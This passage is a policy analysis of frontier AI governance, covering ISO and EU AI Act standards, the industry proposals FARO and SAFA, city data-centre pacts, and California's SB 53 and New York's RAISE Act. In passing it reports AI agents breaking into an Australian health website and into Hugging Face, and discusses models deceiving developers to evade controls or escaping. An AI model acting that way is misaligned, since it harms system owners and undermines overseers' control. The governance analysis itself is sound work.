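| ISO/IEC 22989 | The meaning of common AI terms | What anyone has to do |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | How to organise AI risk management | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | What management system to have | Whether a given model is safe |
| MLCommons safety benchmarks | How to measure a model's answers on set tests | What a company must do about a bad score |

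For many products, a standard is detailed enough by itself. A factory can build a shipping container from a document that lists dimensions and strength requirements. Frontier AI also needs technical specifications, which are precise instructions for testing a model and go out of date quickly. Government safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons write most of them. An ISO certificate may therefore do little to help a court or regulator judge whether a developer tested properly.

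### How a voluntary standard gains force

Voluntary standards become obligations most directly when laws cite them. A legislature can require companies to follow a named standard. It can also leave the standard voluntary but treat companies that follow it as having met the law. A company that chooses another method must then show that it complies, as with the EU code of practice.

Procurement can make a voluntary standard obligatory without legislation. A government can refuse to buy AI from suppliers that lack a certificate, and a supplier that wants the business has to get one. But a buyer can also use this power to loosen safeguards. The US defence department made "any lawful use" of AI a procurement condition, which required suppliers to drop their own limits on use.

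Private contracts spread standards in the same way. A bank that buys an AI service can require ISO/IEC 42001 certification in the contract and claim damages if the supplier loses its certificate. In some industries a few dominant buyers have changed their suppliers' conduct this way, which researchers call the "New Walmart Effect". Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it will work as well for frontier AI, because the models' customers are spread over so many industries that few of them can dictate terms.

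Insurers can make a standard a condition of cover, or charge less to companies that follow it. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electrical wiring was new and causing fires, and its tests became a normal requirement for electrical goods. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be rare and possibly too large for any insurer to pay for, so insurance is more likely to spread standards for ordinary failures than for catastrophes.

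Courts use standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Someone harmed by an AI system can point to a published standard that the developer ignored, and the developer can defend itself by showing that it complied. Neither argument is conclusive. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but the court said that a whole industry could be careless. A court could likewise find AI companies careless even if they complied with a weak standard they had written for themselves. Legislators can give compliance more legal weight, as Colorado did in the 2024 version of its AI law, which offered a defence to certain companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework.

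Trade law can give voluntary international standards legal weight. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, countries should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. In 2002 Peru used this rule to win a case against an EU law that reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, although a voluntary international food standard allowed the name for other species too.

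Trade law is a weaker route to binding standards for AI. A country can depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims, and safety is an obvious aim to cite. The WTO agreement also covers only products, and a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019, which makes rulings harder to enforce. Governments have a reason under trade law to start from ISO's text, but few will have to keep it.

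### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on standards more than any other major AI law. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Once they finish a standard, the European Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

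| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with most high-risk rules due to apply from August 2026 |
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, takes effect and postpones the high-risk rules |
| By early December 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286:2026 |
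| 2 December 2027 | Rules start to apply to uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start to apply to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline for the standards supporting the EU AI Act, and partly as a result, the EU postponed the Act's rules for uses such as recruitment by sixteen months. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law's recitals cite the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities. A private body can evidently delay a public law by finishing its work late, which is more influence than most companies had by openly opposing the Act. Nobody has shown that companies on the committees slowed the work deliberately.

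The Commission first proposed to make the new dates for the obligations depend on when the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the obligations will apply whether or not CEN and CENELEC have finished. Further delay would now hurt companies that want an easy way to comply, which gives them a reason to help finish the standards. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail.

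The first standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its systems in line with the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only for Article 17, the article on quality management. The provider must still show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and under human oversight.

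Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, because that standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards unchanged but that experts found others inadequate. Companies may therefore follow one set of standards in Europe and a less demanding international set elsewhere. They might use the European set everywhere to save effort, depending on how much it costs to follow.

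Letting private committees fill in the details of a law also raises questions of legitimacy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the finished texts has also been a problem, because standards bodies earn money by selling them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that such standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in seeing them can outweigh copyright.

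None of this yet governs frontier models specifically. EN 18286 applies to high-risk systems, and developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on the EU code of practice. Experts, companies and officials drafted that code in less than a year, so the EU got detailed guidance for the fastest-changing models by bypassing the standards bodies.

### What standards bodies are suited to

Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion from their interviews. They think traditional standards bodies should leave "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test a new capability, to safety institutes and industry groups. ISO and IEC should write higher-level rules for "trailing-edge" problems that experts already understand, and then work with the faster groups to fill in the detail.

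Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first was for newer bodies to replace the traditional ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did when ISO tried to set internet standards. But companies had a commercial reason to make their networks connect, and they have less reason to agree on protection for outsiders. ISO's reputation and its links to certifiers and governments can supply some of the missing pressure to agree. The second was for ISO to speed up, but Roberts and Ziosi think that this would weaken the careful consensus-building that makes people trust its standards, and that ISO would still be slower than its competitors.

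Their study looked closely at fairness in large language models, and interviewees doubted that engineers' committees could settle it. People in different countries disagree about what is fair, and their laws differ. One participant said that a system designed around the "four-fifths rule", an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, would be illegal to use in Britain. One ISO/IEC report avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. This made agreement easier but leaves out the moral question that many people care about most.

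Fairness may be an unusually hard case. Governments disagree less about protecting model weights from theft, so a security standard should be easier to negotiate. How much catastrophic risk to accept is, like fairness, a question of values, and there is much less data on it. The study's advice therefore seems right for security procedures, incident reports and management, but a standard that set the limit for a dangerous capability would probably fail to reach consensus or be too vague to use.

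### Three ways for safety institutes to set standards

Government AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks, could make up for some of these weaknesses. Fort compared three groups of countries in which the institutes might work on standards, rating each on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it would have.

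| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and ways for systems to connect |

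The ratings are Fort's judgements, but they reflect a real problem. A small group of similar countries can move fast, but the countries it leaves out have little reason to adopt the result. SC 42 includes countries such as Brazil, India and Rwanda, but general standards organisations represent them and often depend on industry for technical advice. Fort suggests that safety institutes could advise the national delegations, and that the groups could work in parallel. For instance, the allies might draft a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42.

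Since 2024 the institutes have done more testing than standard-setting. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. This testing gives CAISI knowledge that would be useful to standards committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found only weak links between the institutes and the traditional standards bodies.

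The group of allies has also become less united than Fort assumed. The United States rejects global control of AI, while Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would make its AI standards mandatory for frontier companies operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce the standards and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The rules would include independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The government acted after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health website. The institute's role would be close to the one Fort wanted for such institutes, but the plan covers only one country and has no draft legislation yet.

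The most relevant development between the United States and China is the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026. Fort seems to have been right to name incident response as the most promising subject for the two countries. But the channel came from an agreement between presidents, and there is no sign that it has led to a common standard.

### Proposals for a frontier standards body

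In 2026 the leading American AI companies proposed a new standards body of their own. At the G7 summit in France in June, AI executives asked governments to share oversight with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept, provided that they and civil society take part and that someone can enforce the standards.

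The same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) set out the most detailed version, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" or FARO. Industry would fund it, so it could offer salaries that attract AI experts. A federal agency would supervise it and could veto its decisions, and Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

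FARO would work as follows:

1. A company becomes a member when it has developed a frontier model. The first test could be whether training used more than 10^26 computing operations, until experts can write a test based on dangerous capabilities.
2. The company publishes a safety framework with levels of risk, matching precautions, security measures and a plan for serious incidents.
3. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed its framework.
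4. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company attests to FARO that it has followed the framework and tested the model properly.
5. Once FARO has adopted common benchmarks, auditors could check models against those as well.

The early audits would have limited value because they would measure each company against its own promises, which Stelling and colleagues found were often too vague to check. Under Google's plan, a company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. The public would therefore learn less from these audits than from METR's current work at Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* questions FARO's independence because the companies it regulates would fund it, supply its information and sit on its board.

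On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a related plan. The body he proposed would have a board with a majority of independent technical experts and would test models itself. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would eventually have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This plan is stronger than FARO's early stage because an independent expert would examine the model instead of the paperwork.

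Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but US law requires most brokers to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. An AI body would need similar government support. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA in July, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved.

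That effort stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry first. The three companies then decided to continue alone. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hope to launch the authority (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight.

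SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that SAFA would define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. This could be useful soon because the White House accord leaves the content of its minimum internal standards largely open. Some members of the working group also want SAFA to test models itself because they think CAISI lacks the resources.

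But SAFA would lack the features that make FINRA effective. A broker that FINRA expels can't easily do business, while a developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to take part in SAFA's first round of assessments. Because the leading companies would run SAFA without public supervision, it would also be more open than FARO to Aidan Gomez's charge that these companies are a "cartel". Companies would be most likely to follow SAFA's standards where membership helps them sell their models or defend themselves in court.

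Congress could still give a private body real authority. Three serious bills before Congress in December 2026 would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations to verify models, which could give a reformed SAFA or its auditors an official role. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models and would make companies meet government standards. Private standards would matter most under FRONTIER, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, about as long as ISO's shortest normal schedule.

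### Reaching beyond one country

An American body could influence foreign developers in two ways. The first is access to the US market, which Hassabis's plan would eventually make conditional on passing the tests. This would put little pressure on Chinese developers with few American customers, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis does not explain how he would compel them. Some of these developers publish their models for anyone to download. American authorities could stop US companies from offering those models commercially, but they couldn't withdraw them elsewhere.

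Google instead hopes for reciprocity, in which other governments would accept models that FARO had verified and FARO's standards would become the global benchmark. This could suit a small country without its own testers, but the country would be relying on a body in which it has no seat and over which a US agency has final authority. Allied governments learned in June 2026 how suddenly Washington could cut off their access to Anthropic's models, so they may want to keep their own testers. The EU would also have to reconcile automatic acceptance with the AI Act. Other governments could accept FARO more readily if it accepted their tests in return and based its standards on ISO's where these exist.

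### Standards work between the United States and China

SC 42 already brings American and Chinese experts together. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and ANSI runs its secretariat. Fort describes ISO and IEC as fairly successful at technical collaboration on AI, and as better placed than the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose work some large American companies have withdrawn from. The experts can agree on what a term means without either government publicly conceding anything.

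Politics can still interrupt this work. After the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from standards meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technical information there might have been illegal. The Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020 so that they could take part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance, which could draw Chinese experts' effort away from SC 42.

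Standards work can therefore help China and the United States agree on vocabulary, management procedures and perhaps the format of incident reports. It is very unlikely to produce a limit on capabilities or a common pause, because both governments would treat these as questions of national power and either delegation could block consensus. Another weakness is that companies such as OpenAI are absent, so the people who train the models may give little weight to a text that Chinese and American standards experts approve.

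An incident-report format is the most promising next subject. The two governments have already agreed to exchange warnings, and a warning is easier to act on if both sides use the same severity categories and describe what a model did in the same way. SC 42 would probably take at least 18 months to publish such a format. CAISI and a Chinese institute could draft a short version much sooner and then send it to the committee. Drafting it together would also show whether the two countries' experts can agree on anything that developers would have to use.

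## Cities, states and provinces

US states can require AI developers to report incidents, and California already does for some incidents. Standards committees lack this power, although American and Chinese experts could use them to agree on a format for the reports. Cities have much weaker legal powers over AI companies than states do, but they have some influence over the land, water and electricity that data centres need.

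### Permission, purchasing and lawmaking

Local governments can directly affect frontier AI development because developers train their models in data centres, which need planning permission. A city council can refuse a data centre, limit its noise or put conditions on its water use. But planners don't assess the models trained there, so a refusal changes where and when a company gets computing power, not how carefully it develops AI.

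Public purchasing mainly affects how AI is used locally. A city that buys an AI system to process building permits can insist on accuracy tests or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the supplier can usually meet those terms without changing how it trains its next model. The law also limits the use of purchasing to influence conduct abroad. In the 1990s a Massachusetts law penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business in Burma. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 2000 because it interfered with federal sanctions.

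Only lawmaking can affect how a developer assesses and controls a model before release. US states have broad power to legislate, whereas cities generally have only the powers that a state or national government gives them. Some regional governments outside the US also make laws or set subsidies, but the examples relevant to AI mostly concern buildings. C40's *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact*, a web page on city policies, describes a June 2026 law in Lombardy that speeds up approval for carbon-neutral data centres that reuse their waste heat. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu offers discounts to data centres that get at least 30 per cent of their electricity from wind and solar power.

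### The Global Urban Data Centres Pact

The most ambitious attempt by cities to use their power over building permits across borders began with the mayors of Melbourne and Phoenix, who worried about how much electricity and water data centres would use. Melbourne's planned sites alone could use up to 4 per cent of the city's drinking water. City of Phoenix's *Mayors of Melbourne and Phoenix call for local leaders* describes how the two gathered mayors from ten cities at a summit in Rio held by C40, an alliance of nearly 100 cities that works on climate change. C40 launched the resulting pact in London on 23 June 2026.

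The text, C40's *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact* (2026), sets out what an acceptable urban data centre would look like:

1. Developers reuse old industrial land where they can, displace nobody, and choose sites with local government to limit noise, heat and air pollution.
2. Operators burn no fossil fuels on site and cause no fossil-fuel plant to open, reopen or stay open longer. They add enough renewable power or storage to match their demand, avoid using drinking water and put waste heat to use.
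3. Operators pay for the upgrades they need to energy, water and network infrastructure. Their charges depend partly on their environmental performance, and surplus revenue goes into local funds.
4. Operators publish data on sustainability and public health, consult residents and favour local suppliers.

Mayors who sign the pact promise only to put forward this vision and to call on the industry to join them. The pact has no penalties or deadlines, and no minimum that each city must write into its own rules. It also doesn't cover AI models, so a data centre could meet every condition while a company used it to train a dangerous system.

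The launch announcement, C40's *Mayors from around the world unite* (2026), names 41 founding cities. Quezon City in the Philippines joined later, so C40's current list has 42. Some early reports gave lower figures, such as 40 in Malay Mail (2026) and 38 in the trade publication DCNN. Seventeen of the 42 cities are in the United States, and the others include London, Mumbai, Nairobi, Rio de Janeiro and Sydney. No Chinese city has signed. Dubai and Hobart have not signed either, although their mayors took part in the Rio meeting.

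The mayors' main argument is that a city that sets strict terms may lose an investment to a laxer neighbour, and if every city fears this, all of them end up with worse terms than they want. WTOP News' *40 mayors worldwide endorse a pact to shape data center development* (2026) quotes Melbourne's lord mayor, Nicholas Reece, who wants to avoid a "race to the bottom between cities". Kate Gallego of Phoenix said a unified front would keep developers from looking for communities that cannot bargain for themselves.

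Cities face the same kind of dilemma here as AI developers do over safety, and in both cases a party can make a shared promise without keeping it. A city can sign and still offer a developer an easy deal. C40's Cassie Sutherland said each city would have to turn the vision into its own regulations or guidelines, and mayors need other officials, utilities and companies to agree.

Some cities already have binding rules. Phoenix requires a special permit for data centres outside industrial areas and limits their noise at night to 45 decibels. Projects that use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day must recycle 30 per cent of it. Milan maps where data centres may and may not be built. Seattle's council voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium. These rules bind developers independently of the pact, though the pact may help other cities copy them.

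### How much frontier computing lies in signatory cities

Acting together gives cities bargaining power only if they include most of the places where developers would be willing to build. For frontier AI, the signatory cities include very few of these places. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, counted 99 sites in late November 2026, with a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The five largest, in or near Memphis, New Carlisle (Indiana), Abilene (Texas), New Albany (Ohio) and Atlanta, account for about 28 per cent of that capacity, and none is in a signatory city.

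Lincoln, Nebraska, is the clearest exception. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* (2026) puts Google's site there at 141 megawatts, or 0.9 per cent of the tracked total, and projects that it will double in size by late 2027. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, also shows a 41-megawatt site in greater Melbourne, about ten kilometres west of the centre and apparently outside the area that Reece's council governs. Together the two sites have little more than 1 per cent of the tracked capacity. The signatories' share could be higher, because other tracked sites may lie within their boundaries.

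The tracker is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in September that *AI data centers* covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. It concentrates on sites that will eventually reach about 100 megawatts, so it will miss many small urban data centres. C40 counts more than 1,700 data centres across its whole network, so the signatories' share of all computing is probably much larger than their share of the biggest AI sites.

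The largest sites matter most for frontier development because concentrating computing power in one place makes it easier to train more capable models. Companies build in cities mainly to be near customers and respond to them quickly, which is unnecessary for a training run that lasts weeks. The pact's members therefore have more influence over where AI systems process everyday requests than over where developers train the next model.

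Developers can also build just outside a signatory city. Epoch AI's *Stream Phoenix* (2026) describes a 64-megawatt site in Goodyear, a separate city west of Phoenix where Phoenix's zoning rules do not apply. The tracker also lists a Microsoft site in Goodyear, and Google has one in Mesa, east of Phoenix. The pact's own brochure includes photographs of Google data centres in Council Bluffs and New Albany, neither of which has signed.

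The five data centers with the greatest planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all outside the signatory cities. Malaysia has attracted interest from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, but no city in Southeast Asia signed at the launch. Several told C40 that national policies or other complications prevented them from signing.

Reece doubts that strict rules will drive developers away from Melbourne, since developers go where they can find power, land and customers. He may be right about data centres that serve local businesses. In that case, cities can ask for better terms without losing the investment. This is good for their residents but would not slow frontier development. Refusing data centres would slow it only if suitable land and power became scarce everywhere. A one-year moratorium in Seattle does little to slow a company that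 can build a working site on empty land elsewhere in under two years.

Planning records may be more useful to frontier AI governance than planning refusals. Epoch AI's estimate for Lincoln draws on a rezoning approval and a land-use application. Amsterdam, which has not signed the pact, makes data centres publish quarterly figures for electricity and water use. If the places that host the largest sites did the same, outsiders could compare the figures with a company's claim to have paused a training run. The comparison would be rough, because one site can run many jobs at once and a company could replace the paused run with other work. Still, the demand for published data is the part of the pact most relevant to frontier AI, although concern for residents' bills and health prompted it.

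### City diplomacy on AI

Cities have also tried to influence AI policy. Bloomberg Philanthropies (2026) and Johns Hopkins University set up the Mayors AI Forum in April 2026 with Bogotá, Boston, Buenos Aires, Kyiv, London, Madrid, Nairobi, San Antonio, San Francisco and Tokyo. The founders complained that companies, legislators and international bodies make the important choices about AI largely without mayors. They want developers to work with mayors while designing their tools.

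The Forum has so far produced a membership list and a plan. Government Technology's *International Mayors AI Forum Looks to Wield Local Influence* (2026) says the Forum will share its research and policy positions with a wider network of cities, but no positions have appeared yet. The Forum's stated interests are public services, jobs and energy use, and its launch announcement does not mention catastrophic risks. San Francisco's membership could still be valuable, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there and the city's mayor can easily meet their executives. At the launch, however, he talked about equipping city workers with AI.

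A Chinese forum produced more signed agreements. On 5 November 2026 Hangzhou opened its tenth meeting for mayors of sister cities and other partners, with representatives of 27 cities in 18 countries. Yao (2026), in *全球27城的市长、议长和市长代表齐聚杭州 AI驱动创新 友城共话合作*, reports that Hangzhou signed a memorandum with Mbale in Uganda, whose mayor hoped for cooperation on coffee, tourism and smart-city projects. Hangzhou also exchanged a letter of intent with Naples. Other agreements linked economic zones, a vocational college and two museums.

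The forum also issued a joint initiative on "AI for good". One phrase calls for cities to advance innovation and safety governance together, which is the closest any of these meetings came to frontier risks. The initiative sets no safety measure that a city or company could follow. Hangzhou is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, and its officials could have invited foreign mayors to discuss how frontier developers test their models, but the programme instead included visits to a silk museum and the robot maker Unitree.

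Urban7, a group of city networks from the G7 countries, has the most formal standing. Columbia Global Centers' *U.S. Mayors and the Rising International Engagement of Cities* (2026) reports that Urban7's June 2026 summit in Nancy was its first since the G7 recognised cities as an official engagement group. Such groups can send recommendations to the G7, but national leaders do not have to adopt them. The mayors adopted a Nancy Declaration and discussed migration, supply chains and sport at a closing event in Paris, but Columbia's account of that event does not mention AI. In the same month, AI executives spoke directly to the G7's leaders and offered to share oversight.

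Outside funding may help explain what these groups discuss. *City Diplomacy in a Fragmented World* (Martinez and Galceran-Vercher, 2025) finds that most city networks now work through partnerships that supply critical funding, and calls for research into how this affects their agendas. Bloomberg Philanthropies founded the Mayors AI Forum and hosted the event at which C40 launched the data centres pact. Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet and Google, sits on the Bloomberg Philanthropies board and praised the Forum at its launch. This doesn't show that Google kept frontier risks off the agenda, because mayors have their own good reasons to talk about services and electricity bills, which their voters notice every month.

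### What California and New York require

US states can impose duties on developers directly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then rewrote much of it to resemble SB 53.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
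| Starts to apply | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than 10^26 computing operations used on a model, and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours |
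| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, the framework must explain how a company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk and how it protects model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators had in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and cannot punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

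The most important provision makes a company's own promises binding by letting California's attorney general seek a fine if a large developer fails to follow its published framework. A company can still weaken the framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have made it harder for developers to drop their pause pledges without explanation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise little, and Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's separate framework for California suggests this may already be happening.

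Neither law sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be or lets officials block a release. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that ban in negotiations.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers the loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured, so an escape that harms only computers may not count. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone. OpenAI would have had to report the hack only under a different clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue either way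 about whether the hack met those conditions.

Based on the race models, the fines will probably deter little, because they do not slow an offender down and are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. The laws probably work better as a source of evidence. The state can sue a company over a false statement in its published framework, and an employee who sees the company break its own rules can report it to an official.

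### How one state's rule can reach other places

California and New York are too valuable for most developers to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. A company based elsewhere cannot escape either law by training its models in Texas, because the duties apply to developers regardless of where their data centers are. Smaller Chinese developers may fall below the thresholds. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company that has no assets there and only offers its models for download.

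A rule spreads most easily when a company would find it expensive to behave differently in each place. Carmakers often sold cars that met California's emissions rules in many other states because building a separate model was uneconomic. Political scientists call this the "California effect". An AI developer likewise usually trains a single model for the whole world. If it improves its security or risk assessment to satisfy California, customers in Kenya and Japan also benefit, and people anywhere can read a framework it publishes.

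Other duties are of little use outside the state. Companies send their incident reports to a Californian office, which keeps them out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A foreign government could learn about a dangerous type of failure from these summaries, but much too late to respond. To get a timely warning, it would have to hear from the company directly or have an arrangement with the US federal government.

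States can also influence conduct elsewhere when other legislatures copy their laws. New York gave up its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases when it followed California, which shows that copying can lower standards as well as spread them. Companies now have nearly identical duties in the two states, which are among the country's largest markets.

### Preemption and "reverse federalism"

Preemption needs an act of Congress, and an early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state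 statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. No preemption statute had passed by early December, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to apply from January. The December 2025 order said that the administration's proposed legislation should not preempt states' rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, or on their own purchasing and use of AI. State and local governments would thus lose the power to regulate AI development, which matters more to the safety of frontier models than either of the powers they would keep.

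Preemption can help or harm safety. A federal law with strong testing requirements would reach developers in every state, and national officials are better placed to handle classified threats and negotiate with China. The effect depends on whether Congress sets a maximum or a minimum that states can exceed. The worst result for safety would be a law that blocked state rules and put little in their place.

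OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which several states would pass closely matching laws instead of waiting for Congress to act. Those laws would become a national standard in practice and a draft for Congress. According to the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI supports state laws that require independent audits, which would go beyond what California and New York now require.

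The plan is more realistic than waiting for a divided Congress, and officials could see how a rule worked in California before applying it to everyone. It also suits OpenAI, because a company that helps write the first state's law can ask other states not to depart from it, and a state that wanted something stricter would be accused of breaking the common standard. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat companies as meeting state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have reduced duplicate paperwork, but also let companies satisfy a binding law through voluntary commitments. Each new state law should therefore be judged on what it adds, such as an auditor with real access, rather than how well it matches the others.

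### Cities and states compared

City pacts are far more international than state laws. The data centres pact has signatories on six continents, including cities in India, Kenya and Brazil, whose residents cannot vote in California. Mayors can sign such pacts easily because the texts commit them to so little. State laws cover only a few jurisdictions, but a developer that ignores California's SB 53 can be taken to court.

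Cities cannot easily add AI safety conditions to building permits. A developer could sue on the ground that a model's behaviour has nothing to do with land use, or build in the next town. California's SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot write its own rules on this for OpenAI and Anthropic, although both companies are based there. The White House wants Congress to override California's AI rules in a similar way.

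The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for their binding agreements with foreign powers. California could not promise South Korea immediate access to its incident reports, as a national government might. But foreign legislators can copy California's SB 53 without US federal approval, and their version would remain in force even if Congress preempted the original.

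## Unofficial diplomacy and private convening

Scientists, former officials and charities cannot make treaties, but they can talk to people whose governments distrust each other and work out terms before any minister has to defend them. Their methods include Track 2 talks, private meetings with a famous host, and public appeals. Their influence depends on whether officials or companies later act on what they heard.

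### How bridge-building works

Organisers first look for participants whose own side will listen to them. If they choose an outspoken critic with no contacts at home, nobody in authority will read the report afterwards. The most useful participants are often former officials, such as the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, or senior scientists who advise ministries. Companies tend to send executives and lobbyists. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute that surveyed and interviewed experts, recommend inviting the people who develop the models instead.

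Participants talk in private, usually under a rule against quoting each other, so that they can try out an idea and drop it without embarrassment. They also need to agree on what words mean, so experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing compiled a shared glossary of AI terms. Some US–China talks have used simulations and tabletop exercises, which the ITU credits with moving the discussion from abstract principles to practical risk management. An exercise can show, for instance, that one side would treat an escaped AI agent as an accident and the other would treat it as an attack.

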